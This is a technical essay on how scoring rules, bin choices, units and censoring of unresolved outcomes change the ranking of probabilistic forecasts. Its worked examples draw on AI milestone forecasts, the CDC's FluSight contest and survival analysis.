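A football match has three ordered outcomes: a home win, a draw and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton reviewed nine earlier studies of football forecasts and found that none had used a scoring rule that accounts for this order. They then invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and decided which forecast deserved the better score. Of the rules they tried, only the ranked probability score (RPS) gave the better score to the forecast they had chosen in all five matches.

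Constantinou and Fenton's most disputed case is a match that ends in a home win. In the version Wheatcroft reproduces, one forecast gives probabilities of 0.57 to a home win, 0.33 to a draw and 0.10 to an away win, and the other gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Constantinou and Fenton favour the first, although it gave the home win a lower probability. They argue that it would have been more useful to a gambler betting against an away win.

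Wheatcroft answers that such a gambler needs a yes-or-no forecast, which an evaluator should score separately. A forecaster can be good at judging the chance of an away win but poor at telling home wins from draws. A small change to the first forecast would also reverse the ranking. Its RPS is 0.195 and the second forecast's is 0.200, but moving three percentage points of the first from the draw to the away win raises its RPS to 0.202.

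Wheatcroft proposes a different test, which measures how often each rule picks a forecaster who always knows the true probabilities over one who doesn't, after a given number of matches. The first experiment used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts. For each match, the simulation chose one forecast of the pair at random as the truth and drew a result from it. One forecaster always reported the true probabilities, and the other reported the other forecast in the pair.

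The log score generally picked the right forecaster more often than the RPS. Its advantage was clearest where both forecasts gave the home win 0.60 and differed only in how they divided the remaining 0.40 between a draw and an away win. There, the RPS improved much more slowly than the log score or the Brier score as matches accumulated, even though a distance-sensitive rule might be expected to help most in such a case. The log score did worse in one of the five cases when there were very few matches.

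In a second, more realistic experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches into probabilities, treated one set as the true probabilities for each simulated match, and gave the weaker forecaster a similar set from another match. When the two forecasts were very close, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they were further apart, the log score generally still did significantly better than the other two, which showed no clear difference from each other.

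The log score's advantage is expected from statistical theory. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, choosing the one who gave the observed outcomes the higher probability, as the log score does, gives the best chance of being correct. On a single question, the log score picks the right forecaster 60% of the time if A's probabilities are true and 90% if B's are, an average of 75%. The RPS does so 85% and 60% of the time, an average of 72.5%.

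The experiments show that the advantage can be noticeable in practice, but they cover only cases where a forecaster is exactly right. Wheatcroft leaves the choice between imperfect forecasters mostly to future work. Evaluators of AI milestone forecasts face that choice, and it depends on which errors do the most harm.

### What forecasting platforms chose

Good Judgment Open credits near misses on ordered questions. Metaculus considered doing the same when it revised its scoring system, and surveyed its users. Many found it counterintuitive that a local score gives no reward for being closer to the outcome, but many also found distance-sensitive scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, the kind of case Du describes. The results were "fairly split", and Metaculus kept its local scores, which it considered a bit simpler.

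In 2023 Metaculus analysed 88 resolved AI questions with continuous answers, on which 1,114 users had made 13,683 predictions. It compared two ways of combining these predictions. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with better records and then extremizes the result, pushing it towards greater certainty. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over the time the question was open.

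| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| Log score (higher is better) | about 0.97 | about 0.84 | 0 |

The uniform forecast's log score of zero assumes Metaculus' usual scale. The simpler Community Prediction scored better than the Metaculus Prediction on both rules. Its improvement over the uniform forecast was about 10% larger on the CRPS and about 15% larger on the log score. Both aggregates clearly beat the uniform forecast on the CRPS, but Metaculus didn't report whether the gap between them was statistically significant.

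One of the analysis's authors attributed the wider gap to overconfidence. The Community Prediction was already too certain on the questions where it did worst, and extremizing made it more so. Suppose a forecaster submits a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the rescaled range, and an aggregation method narrows it to 0.07. If the outcome falls exactly at the centre, the CRPS improves by 0.007 and the log score by 0.36. If the outcome falls 0.30 away, the CRPS worsens by 0.017 and the log score, before any floor, by 4.33. One such miss cancels the gain from about two direct hits on the CRPS and twelve on the log score.

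Whether this favours the log score depends on what the forecasts are for. Metaculus wants to forecast rare and consequential events, and says it uses the log score partly because it is sensitive to small probabilities. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether forecasts were roughly right may not want a few extreme misses to decide the ranking.

The same author thought that local rules have more appealing theoretical properties but in practice "likely add noise". A and B show how this can happen. A leads B by 1.79 on the log score if the milestone arrives on the last day of year 2, but B leads by 0.18 if it arrives a day later. A's lead on the RPS is 0.13 in both cases, because both forecasters gave the same probability of arrival by the end of year 2. The swing in the log score is informative if B had good reasons for thinking year 2 unlikely and year 3 likely, but it is mostly noise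 if B drew the curve with a few sliders and never thought about the dip.

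## How bin edges, question ranges and units change the ranking

The ranking of A and B depends on the scoring rule and on how the evaluator sets up the question. The evaluator chooses where each bin ends, which dates or values the question covers, and what units to measure them in. Each of these choices can reverse the ranking even if the forecasts, the outcome and the scoring rule stay the same.

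### Merging and splitting bins

Suppose the evaluator uses three bins instead of five: year 1, years 2–3, and year 4 or later. A's probabilities become 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, and B's become 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. If the milestone falls in year 3, A now has the better log score, ln 0.55 = −0.598 against ln 0.35 = −1.050, although B led with the original bins. A's score now counts the 0.30 it placed on year 2, while B's counts only an extra 0.05. The 0.30 that A placed on year 4 still doesn't count, although year 4 is also one year off.

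For the RPS, by contrast, merging bins removes the squared errors at the boundaries inside the new bins and leaves the others unchanged. Without the boundaries at the ends of years 2 and 4, A scores 0.0025 + 0.16 = 0.1625 and B scores 0.09 + 0.1225 = 0.2125. A still leads, but by 0.05 instead of 0.13, because much of its lead came from the end of year 4.

B has the smaller squared error at only one boundary, the end of year 3. An evaluator can therefore put B ahead on the RPS by keeping that boundary and removing those at the ends of years 1 and 4.

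| Bins (outcome in year 3) | A's log score | B's log score | A's RPS | B's RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or later | −1.386 | **−1.204** | **0.295** | 0.425 |
| Year 1, years 2–3, year 4 or later | **−0.598** | −1.050 | **0.1625** | 0.2125 |
| Years 1–2, year 3, year 4 or later | −1.386 | **−1.204** | 0.2825 | **0.245** |
| Years 1–2, year 3 or later | −0.431 | −0.431 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |

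There are 15 ways to divide the five original bins into two or more groups of neighbours. On the log score, A leads in seven, B leads in six, and two are ties. On the RPS, A leads in 12, B leads in two, and one is a tie. The RPS ranking is steadier in this example because merging bins removes only some of the terms in its sum, whereas merging the outcome's bin with a neighbour changes the only probability the log score uses.

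Both rules remain proper for any set of bins, provided the evaluator fixes the edges in advance. An evaluator who sets them after the milestone arrives can choose which forecaster scores best. If a bin merges two years, the rules are no longer strictly proper for the yearly forecast, because forecasters get the same score however they divide their probability between those years.

Splitting bins also changes scores, because the RPS counts every boundary equally and so gives more influence to periods with more boundaries. If the evaluator splits year 1 into 12 months and both forecasters spread that year's probability evenly, B's RPS rises from 0.425 to 0.741, while A's rises only from 0.295 to 0.304. Weighting each boundary by the length of its bin largely avoids this problem, and the CRPS avoids it entirely by integrating over time.

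### FluSight and the moving window

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest, since the 2013/14 season. In 2016/17, teams made weekly forecasts of seven quantities: the level of flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the level at the peak. The level was the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms, divided into bins 0.1 percentage points wide.

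The number of neighbouring bins that earned credit changed over time. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that credited one bin on each side of the correct one for every quantity. By 2016/17, the window had grown to five bins on each side for illness levels but was still one week on each side for dates. The wider window made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the illness data. Bracher lists a dozen papers that adopted this "multibin" score.

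The multibin score resembles merging bins, except that the merged bin moves with the outcome. This gives equal credit to predictions that are equally early or late, but it makes the score improper. If FluSight had instead divided the season into fixed three-week blocks, the log score would have remained proper. But if one block had covered weeks 8 to 10 and the peak had come in week 10, a team that predicted week 8 would have earned full credit, while a team that predicted week 11 would have earned nothing.

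Bracher's proof makes the earlier argument about blurring exact. If the window includes *d* bins on each side of the outcome, the blurred forecast replaces each probability with the average over its own window of 2*d* + 1 bins. The multibin score is the ordinary log score of this blurred forecast plus ln(2*d* + 1), a constant that is the same for everyone. (The proof adds empty bins at both ends so that the blurred probabilities still sum to 1.)

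In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.270, while claiming certainty about week 4 scores 0, the maximum, if the peak falls in any of those weeks. In another example, the forecaster thinks week 4 has a probability of 1/3 and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a probability of 1/6 each. The best submission puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4, the most likely week, which raises the expected score from the honest forecast's −0.637 to −0.462. A third forecaster thinks the peak has a 60% chance of falling in week 2 and smaller chances of falling in later weeks, but does best by giving week 3 about 91%.

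The next table gives the results for all seven quantities in Bracher's test on the Los Alamos team's forecasts.

| Quantity | Original forecasts' average score | Rewritten forecasts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Illness level one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 |
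| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Level at the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

For the start of the season, the change from −0.39 to −0.33 means that the geometric mean probability in the window rose from 68% to 72%, although the rewritten forecasts contained no new information about influenza. These scores are based on real outcomes, but they cover only one team and one season, so they show that the gain is possible, not how large it would be for others.

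The organisers already knew that the score was improper and had said so in their own evaluation of the contest. Their published reply to Bracher, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, discussed how useful different rules are in public health. Bracher argued that organisers should evaluate forecasts with a proper rule and could report easily understood measures alongside it. At least one competing team, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, already used a proper rule, the ordinary log score, to weight the models in its combined forecast and for most internal evaluation (*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, 2018).

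*Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change of rule in 2019/20 to Bracher's letter and the reply. FluSight still raised any score below −10 to −10. Forecasters can gain very little from this smaller departure from propriety because it affects only bins with probabilities of around one in 20,000 or less.

The scoring changed again when FluSight switched to forecasts of hospital admissions in 2021/22. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the illness forecasts for 2014/15 to 2019/20 with the log score, and the later hospital forecasts with the weighted interval score on a logarithmic scale. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also ranks models by their weighted interval score, relative to a baseline model that scores 1. The weighted interval score needs no bins,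 but it measures distance, so the evaluator has to choose a scale.

### Open-ended bins and question ranges

An open-ended bin hides how late a forecaster expects the event. In the running example, the last bin covers every date after year 4. Similarly, the narrow bins in FluSight's illness questions stopped at 13%, and a single bin covered everything from 13% to 100%.

Suppose the milestone arrives in year 8. B gave the last bin 0.30 and A gave it 0.10, so B leads on the log score by ln 3 = 1.099. Now suppose the evaluator had asked for yearly probabilities further into the future. A would have spread its 0.10 evenly over years 5 to 8, and B would have spread its 0.30 evenly over the 30 years from year 5 to year 34. A would then have given year 8 a probability of 0.025 and B 0.010, so A would have led by ln 2.5 = 0.916. B was right to give a late arrival more probability than A did, but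 A was more specific about when a late arrival would come, and the original bins measure only the first difference.

B has the better (lower) RPS with either set of bins. With the open-ended bin, B scores 1.125 and A scores 1.295. With yearly bins, B scores 3.30 and A scores 4.00, because A gave a probability close to 1 that the milestone would arrive by the end of year 5, and likewise for years 6 and 7.

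A question's range has a similar effect on a platform like Metaculus, which scores a forecast on its probability density if the outcome falls inside the range, and on the probability it gave to an outcome beyond the range if the outcome falls past an open end. If the milestone arrives in year 8, B scores higher on a question covering years 1 to 4, but A scores higher on one covering years 1 to 10.

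The range also determines what counts as chance, because Metaculus' Baseline score compares each forecast with a flat distribution over the range. If B gives year 3 a probability of 0.30, spread evenly over the year, the density is 1.2 times that of the flat distribution on a four-year range and six times on a 20-year range. The same forecast for year 3 therefore gets a log score relative to chance of 0.182 on the first range and 1.792 on the second. The question's author can make every forecaster look more skilful by adding years in which nobody expects the milestone.

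B's lead over A is 0.182 on either range. Metaculus' Peer score averages such differences, so the range affects it much less. The range still has some effect because the platform adds a minimum density to every forecast, and that minimum is lower on a longer range. For example, B's lead over a forecaster who ruled out year 3 grows from 4.79 on the four-year range to 6.39 on the 20-year range.

### Operations or powers of ten

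Units matter most for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as training compute. Suppose one forecaster predicts that a training run will use 10²⁶ operations, another predicts 10²⁷, and the run uses 4×10²⁶. The low forecast misses by 3×10²⁶ operations and the high one by 6×10²⁶, so the low forecast is closer. In powers of ten, the high forecast is closer, because it misses by 0.398 (a factor of 2.5) and the low one misses by 0.602 (a factor of 4).

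The same reversal can happen with full distributions. Suppose each forecaster submits a normal distribution for the power of ten, centred on 26 or 27, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (about a factor of two). The table gives their scores on both scales.

| | Low forecaster | High forecaster | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, in units of 10²⁶ operations | 2.31 | 4.12 | Low |
| CRPS, in powers of ten | 0.438 | 0.254 | High |
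| Log score, density per 10²⁶ operations | −3.949 | −2.815 | High |
| Log score, density per power of ten | −1.729 | −0.595 | High |

Changing the unit reverses the CRPS ranking, but the high forecaster leads by 1.134 on the log score in either unit. The effect of the unit change cancels when one forecaster's log score is subtracted from the other's, as the effect of a bin's width does. Du proves that this cancellation holds for any smooth one-to-one change of scale.

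Du considers it a serious defect that the CRPS can change its ranking in this way. In Du's example, two forecasts of wind speed each have two peaks. The CRPS favours one of them if the speed turns out to be below 11.5. When Du cubes the speeds to represent wind power, the switch comes at a speed of about 11.9. If the speed falls between those values, the winner depends on whether the CRPS is applied to speed or to power, even though the forecasts contain the same information. Someone who uses the CRPS can answer that different errors matter to different people. An engineer planning a power supply may care about the absolute number of operations, while someone studying trends may care about ratios, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter.

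A log score measured against a flat baseline also depends on the scale. On a range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations, a baseline that is flat in operations puts 90% of its probability above 10²⁷, while one that is flat in powers of ten puts a third there. The low forecaster beats the first baseline by 0.655 and loses to the second by 0.630.

The choice of units can change which forecast ranks higher, for both dates and benchmark scores. Suppose one person expects a milestone in two years, another expects it in ten, and it takes five. The two-year forecast is closer in years, but the ten-year forecast is closer as a ratio. Similarly, if two people forecast benchmark scores of 90% and 99% and the result is 96%, the 99% forecast is closer in percentage points. But on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to relate scores to capability, with the steepness set to 1, the 90% forecast is closer,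 missing by 0.98 units of capability compared with 1.42 for the 99% forecast.

### Scoring epidemics on a logarithmic scale

Epidemiologists have studied this choice because infections, like training compute, can grow exponentially. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS or the weighted interval score. They propose using these scores alongside the usual ones.

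For small errors, a difference in natural logarithms is approximately a percentage error. For exponential growth, it also measures the error in the growth rate. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for four years, or 625-fold in all. One forecaster expected fourfold growth a year and another expected 6.25-fold, so each was wrong by a factor of 1.25 a year. Over the four years, they forecast 256-fold and 1,526-fold growth. Measured in operations, the first misses by 369 times the starting amount and the second by 901 times, but their errors are equal on a logarithmic scale. Scoring exponential growth in its original units therefore penalises underestimates of the growth rate less than proportionally equal overestimates.

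The third argument is that a few questions about large quantities can determine an average over many questions, because larger quantities usually come with larger errors. A 20% error on a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations is 10²⁶ operations. Overestimating a run of 10²⁴ operations by a factor of ten produces an error of only 9×10²⁴ operations, which barely affects an average in operations.

Bosse and colleagues tested the effect on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries, made between March 2021 and December 2022 by seven models that regularly submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For two-week-ahead case forecasts in the original units, the weighted interval score was roughly proportional to the median forecast raised to the power 0.88, so a forecast 10,000 times larger would have a score more than 3,000 times larger. After the logarithmic transformation,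 scores for median forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of only about two.

For a single forecast, the models usually ranked in a similar order on both scales, but their average scores changed considerably because the largest penalties fell on different mistakes. In the original units, they went to models that missed a peak and predicted further growth when cases were already falling. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty for failing to predict a new rise from low numbers was larger. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales. On the logarithmic scale, one model that often predicted too high improved its relative score for cases, while the baseline model did worse, partly because it gave substantial probability to zero cases, which is extremely far from any positive number in relative terms.

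Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. Adding 0.001 instead gave the smallest countries the most weight, while adding a very large number produced nearly the same weights as using no logarithm. The same problem with zero would arise for a new benchmark on which models initially score 0%.

A change of scale keeps a rule proper if the change doesn't depend on the forecast or on anything unknown when the forecast is made. An evaluator can safely divide compute forecasts by the size of the largest existing run, but dividing by the eventual outcome can make the rule improper. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of taking logarithms of the forecast and outcome before scoring, can also make the rule improper. When Bosse and colleagues did this with simulated outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster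 did best by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9.

Bins of equal width can also lower scores when the quantity being forecast is large. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* reports that FluSight's bins tended to give lower scores in seasons with more influenza. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is always a tenth of the illness level. FluSight's 11-bin window spans 1.1 percentage points. When centred on the forecast, it contains about 99% of the probability at a level of 2% but only 51% at a level of 8%. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling the bins to match the regional peak, which would not have been possible in a live contest because the peak was still unknown.

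### How far off counts as wrong

A benchmark for language models shows how much a single scaling constant can affect the results. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus, including 139 that ask for a date. A model gives one date, and if it misses by *d* days, its error score is

2/(1 + e^(−0.05*d*)) − 1.

The score is 0 for the correct day and approaches 1 as the forecast moves further from it. Yuan and colleagues limit the score so that a few extreme errors don't dominate the average. The constant 0.05 determines how quickly the score approaches 1.

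| Error in the date | Score with the constant at 0.05 | Score with the constant at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 22 days | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90 days | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 10 years | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With the constant at 0.05, any error over about 120 days rounds to 1.00. Of the 13 models tested, nine had an average date error of 1.00, and three others averaged between 0.97 and 0.99. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models were little better than uninformed guessing at predicting dates. The scores show that the models rarely came within a few weeks of the correct date, but a model that is typically six months off would score about the same as one that is ten years off. The best average, 0.87, comes from only four questions. If the model scored 1.00 on three of them, it was about three weeks off on the fourth. All 13 models are also far behind current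 ones; their training data ended between 2017 and 2023.

For quantities, the benchmark applies the same formula to the absolute error and to the error as a fraction of the true value. The score for absolute error depends on the question's unit. An error of 3×10²⁶ operations scores 1.00 if the unit is one operation and 0.07 if the unit is 10²⁶ operations.

The fractional version has the opposite problem, because errors of ordinary size barely change the score. By the published formula, a model that always answered zero on questions whose correct answers are positive would be off by 100% each time and score 0.025. GPT2-XL scored 0.03, which is what it would have scored if every answer had been off by 120%. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless interpret scores of 0.02 and 0.03 as evidence of strong point predictions.

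Dividing the error by the outcome also encourages low answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a run will use 4×10²⁶ operations and a 40% chance that it will use 10²⁶. The forecaster can expect a smaller error by answering 10²⁶, even though it is the less likely value. That answer is off by 75% if the larger run occurs, for an expected error of 45%, while answering 4×10²⁶ is off by 300% if the smaller run occurs, for an expected error of 120%.

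## Milestones that have not happened when forecasts are scored

When someone scores a set of AI forecasts, many of the milestones will not have happened yet. Statisticians call the dates of these milestones censored, because the evaluator knows only that they are later than the scoring day. Scoring the milestones that AI has already reached and leaving the others until later favours forecasters who predicted early dates, regardless of their skill.

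### How selection rewards early predictions

Suppose there are 100 milestones like the one in the running example, and A's probabilities are correct for all of them. On average, 5 happen in year 1, 30 happen in year 2, and 65 have not happened by the end of year 2. Another forecaster, E, expects the milestones to happen quickly and gives the five bins probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01.

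| Average log score (higher is better) | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 35 milestones reached by the end of year 2 | −1.460 | **−0.520** |
| All 100 at the end of year 2, with 65 scored as "not yet" | **−0.791** | −1.679 |
| All 100, once every outcome is known | **−1.449** | −2.357 |

On the 35 reached milestones, E gave the outcomes about 2.6 times as much probability as A did, on geometric average. E also wrongly ranks ahead of A on the RPS, with an average of 0.137 against 0.724. No scoring rule helps much, because scoring only the reached milestones removes the cases in which E was wrong.

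*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem that always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe. Economists who had predicted the 2007/08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, although a higher court later acquitted them.

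Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and noise with twice the signal's variance. The perfect forecaster knew the signal, and the unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist knew the signal but always raised the forecast by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% |
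|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.46** | 0.96 | **−1.22** | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** | −5.90 | **−1.88** |

An evaluator who looks only at the largest outcomes would prefer the extremist to a good forecaster under either rule. Similarly, scoring milestones early selects those with the earliest dates, which favors a forecaster who always predicts too soon. The reversal disappears when the signal is strong, because a good forecaster can then predict the extreme outcomes. Dates of AI milestones are hard to predict, so evaluators can't count on a strong signal.

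Scoring only some outcomes gives forecasters an incentive to misreport. Under a strictly proper rule, they do best by restricting their beliefs to the outcomes that count and scaling those probabilities up to a total of 1. If only arrivals in the first two years count, A's best report is 0.143 for year 1, 0.857 for year 2 and 0 afterwards. That would raise A's average score on the 35 reached milestones from −1.460 to −0.410, better than E's.

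The same selection can occur less obviously in retrospectives. If a writer waits for a milestone to happen and then looks up what everyone forecast a year earlier, someone who predicts every January that it will come within twelve months will look perfectly accurate, no matter how many of their earlier predictions failed.

Unresolved questions do not bias the scores if dates fixed in advance are the only thing that determines which questions are scored. When researchers scored the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know whether preset dates or the outcomes determined which questions were scored.

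### Scoring "not yet"

The evaluator can avoid the selection by treating "not yet" as an outcome. Suppose the milestone hasn't happened by the end of year 3, an outcome to which A gave a probability of 0.40 and B gave 0.35. Their log scores are ln 0.40 = −0.916 and ln 0.35 = −1.050, so A leads by 0.134. For a continuous forecast, the score is the log of the density at the arrival date if the milestone has arrived by the scoring day *c*, and ln(1 − *F*(*c*)) if it hasn't. Statisticians call this the censored likelihood. It is the ordinary log score with everything after the scoring day merged into one open-ended bin.

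For the RPS, the evaluator similarly adds up the squared errors only at the boundaries up to the scoring day. For a milestone still outstanding at the end of year 3, A scores 0.05² + 0.35² + 0.60² = 0.485 and B scores 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.635.

| No milestone by the end of | A's log score | B's log score | A's RPS so far | B's RPS so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | **−0.051** | −0.357 | **0.0025** | 0.0900 |
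| Year 2 | −0.431 | −0.431 | **0.125** | 0.2125 |
| Year 3 | **−0.916** | −1.050 | **0.485** | 0.635 |
| Year 4 | −2.303 | **−1.204** | 1.295 | **1.125** |

These interim scores are fair, but they can change sharply. A leads under both rules at the end of year 3, but B leads under both a year later if the milestone still has not happened, because A had been fairly sure it would happen by then. The evaluator should therefore fix the scoring day in advance.

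The boundaries must also be the same for every outcome. If the milestone arrives in year 2 and the scoring day is the end of year 3, the score includes the boundary at the end of year 3 but not the one at the end of year 4. On a continuous scale, this score is the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 up to the scoring day and 0 afterwards. It is also the simplest form of the integrated Brier score from survival analysis, where nobody drops out before the scoring day. If A and B spread each year's probability evenly, their scores for a milestone that has not happened by the end of year 3 are 0.279 and 0.393 years.

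In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighted rules of this kind restored the right order even though they concentrated on the largest outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. But in further experiments, weighted rules were generally no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the better of two forecasts, so there is little reason to keep the cut-off once every milestone has a date.

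An evaluator who has records only of the milestones that AI has reached can still score forecasts with the conditional likelihood, another rule that Lerch and colleagues review. The score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability for the correct bin divided by its total probability of arrival before the cut-off. On the 35 reached milestones above, A scores −0.410 and E scores −0.415. Dividing by the total removes the reward for predicting that everything will come early. It also removes most of the difference between A and E, because E's main error was to expect 90% of the milestones within two years when only 35% arrived.

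Forecasts of single percentiles can be scored in the same way. Taggart and colleagues show that pinball loss and interval scores have valid versions for a fixed cut-off. The simplest version treats any forecast or actual date after the cut-off as the cut-off itself. If the milestone has not happened by the end of year 3, A's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 1.67, 2.60 and 3.50 years have losses of 0.333, 0.200 and 0. A's average loss is 0.178 and B's is 0.264. Both forecasters' 75th percentiles lie beyond the cut-off, so they have not yet been tested.

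Taggart and colleagues prove that no such rule exists for forecasts of the mean. Suppose two people give the same probabilities up to the cut-off at the end of year 3, and both give a 40% chance of a later arrival. If one places that 40% in year 5 and the other in year 50, their means differ by 18 years, but no event before the cut-off could distinguish their forecasts.

The forecast may also stop at the cut-off. One of Taggart and colleagues' applications is a flood model that predicts a river's height for the next 168 hours. If the predicted height stays below the flood threshold throughout, the model shows only that the predicted flood time is more than 168 hours away. The same rules still work because they never use the missing part of the forecast. Similarly, if a survey's last bin is "2030 or later", the lack of detail within that bin does not affect the score when the evaluator scores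 the survey at the start of 2030.

### Results from survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Its data are usually messier than a list of milestones with one scoring day, because patients leave a study at different times and for different reasons. For decades researchers used scores for such data without proving that those scores were proper.

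Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, examined several popular scores and found that only the censored likelihood was proper without special conditions on who dropped out. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four standard rules to censored data. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derived most of these scores by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then applying an ordinary proper rule.

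All the positive results in the table assume that the date observation ends is independent of the event date, at least among cases with the same known characteristics.

| Score | Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Censored log score | Proper | Any bins must be narrow, or one must end exactly at the cut-off |
| Survival-CRPS | Improper | None: it fails even with one fixed cut-off |
| Brier and integrated Brier scores, reweighted for dropouts | Proper in some cases | Dropping out is unrelated to the characteristics of the case, and its distribution is known exactly |
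| Yanagisawa's pinball, Brier and ranked probability scores | Proper in theory | The weights must come from the true distribution of event dates |
| Jonkers and colleagues' CRPS, Brier and pinball scores | Proper | The distribution of dropout times is correct and is the same for every forecaster |

Like the valid rule, the Survival-CRPS adds up squared errors to the cut-off when the event has not happened. But once the event has happened, it also counts errors after the cut-off, which penalizes any probability placed there. Admitting that the event may come after the cut-off can therefore only worsen a forecaster's score. With yearly bins and a cut-off at the end of year 3, B expects a penalty of 0.65 × 0.30² = 0.0585 at the end of year 4, and can remove it by claiming that the milestone is certain to arrive by then. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution had a worse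 Survival-CRPS (3.884) than a false one (1.646). The censored log score ranked them correctly, at −0.513 and −0.626.

The reweighted Brier score gives extra weight to cases still under observation to make up for those that have dropped out. If half the cases have dropped out by year 3, each remaining one counts double. This works only if the dropouts resemble the cases that stay. When Rindt and colleagues simulated dropouts that depended on a case's characteristics, a false forecast scored better than the true one, 0.204 against 0.220 (lower is better).

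Yanagisawa instead averages the penalties for "yes" and "no" when a case dropped out before a boundary, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the event happened by that boundary. The correct weight for "yes" is the true probability that the event came between the dropout and the boundary, which nobody knows. If the evaluator takes the weight from the forecast, the forecast is scored against its own prediction. Suppose the last observation is at the end of year 3, and a forecaster claims that the milestone is certain to arrive by the end of year 4. "Yes" then gets a weight of 1 and the forecast gets a penalty of zero at that boundary, although nobody has observed year 4.

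Jonkers and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong in four simulated settings, each with five forecasts. Their own scores ranked the true distribution first in every setting. The version of Yanagisawa's ranked probability score that took its weights from the forecast ranked the true distribution second in two settings and last in one. The true distribution ranked first when the weights were correct. Yanagisawa had already concluded that, of the four extensions, only a simple form of the log score was suitable for evaluation.

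That simple form is slightly wrong when the scoring day falls inside a bin, because it counts only the probability after the end of the bin. Halfway through year 3, A's probability that the milestone has not happened yet is 0.525 if A spread year 3's probability evenly over the year, but the simple form would use 0.40. Yanagisawa's experiments suggested using more than 16 bins. With only a few yearly bins, the evaluator can avoid the error by scoring at the end of a year.

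Much of this is unnecessary for AI milestones with a planned scoring day. The evaluator knows the cut-off for every question, even when questions opened at different times, and can apply it directly without weights. Independence also holds if the schedule alone determines the cut-off. It can fail if organisers stop tracking some questions early. For example, they might drop a benchmark because progress on it has stalled, and the missing milestones would then tend to be late ones. Jonkers and colleagues note that evaluators generally can't tell from the data alone how much this dependence distorts the scores.

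Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, are more pessimistic about both the censored log score and the reweighted Brier scores. They show that these can become improper if some events never happen and observation of some cases never ends. Their average covers only cases with a finite recorded time, so a case with neither an event nor a dropout is left out. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of being outstanding on some date, including a 40% chance of never happening, and organisers are still tracking 80% of such questions on that date and will track 50% for ever. By their formula, the best report of the chance that the milestone is outstanding is then 47% instead of 60%.

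Scoring only the milestones that have happened biases the average, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Recording every outstanding milestone as "not yet" on the scoring day includes those cases in the average and removes the bias.

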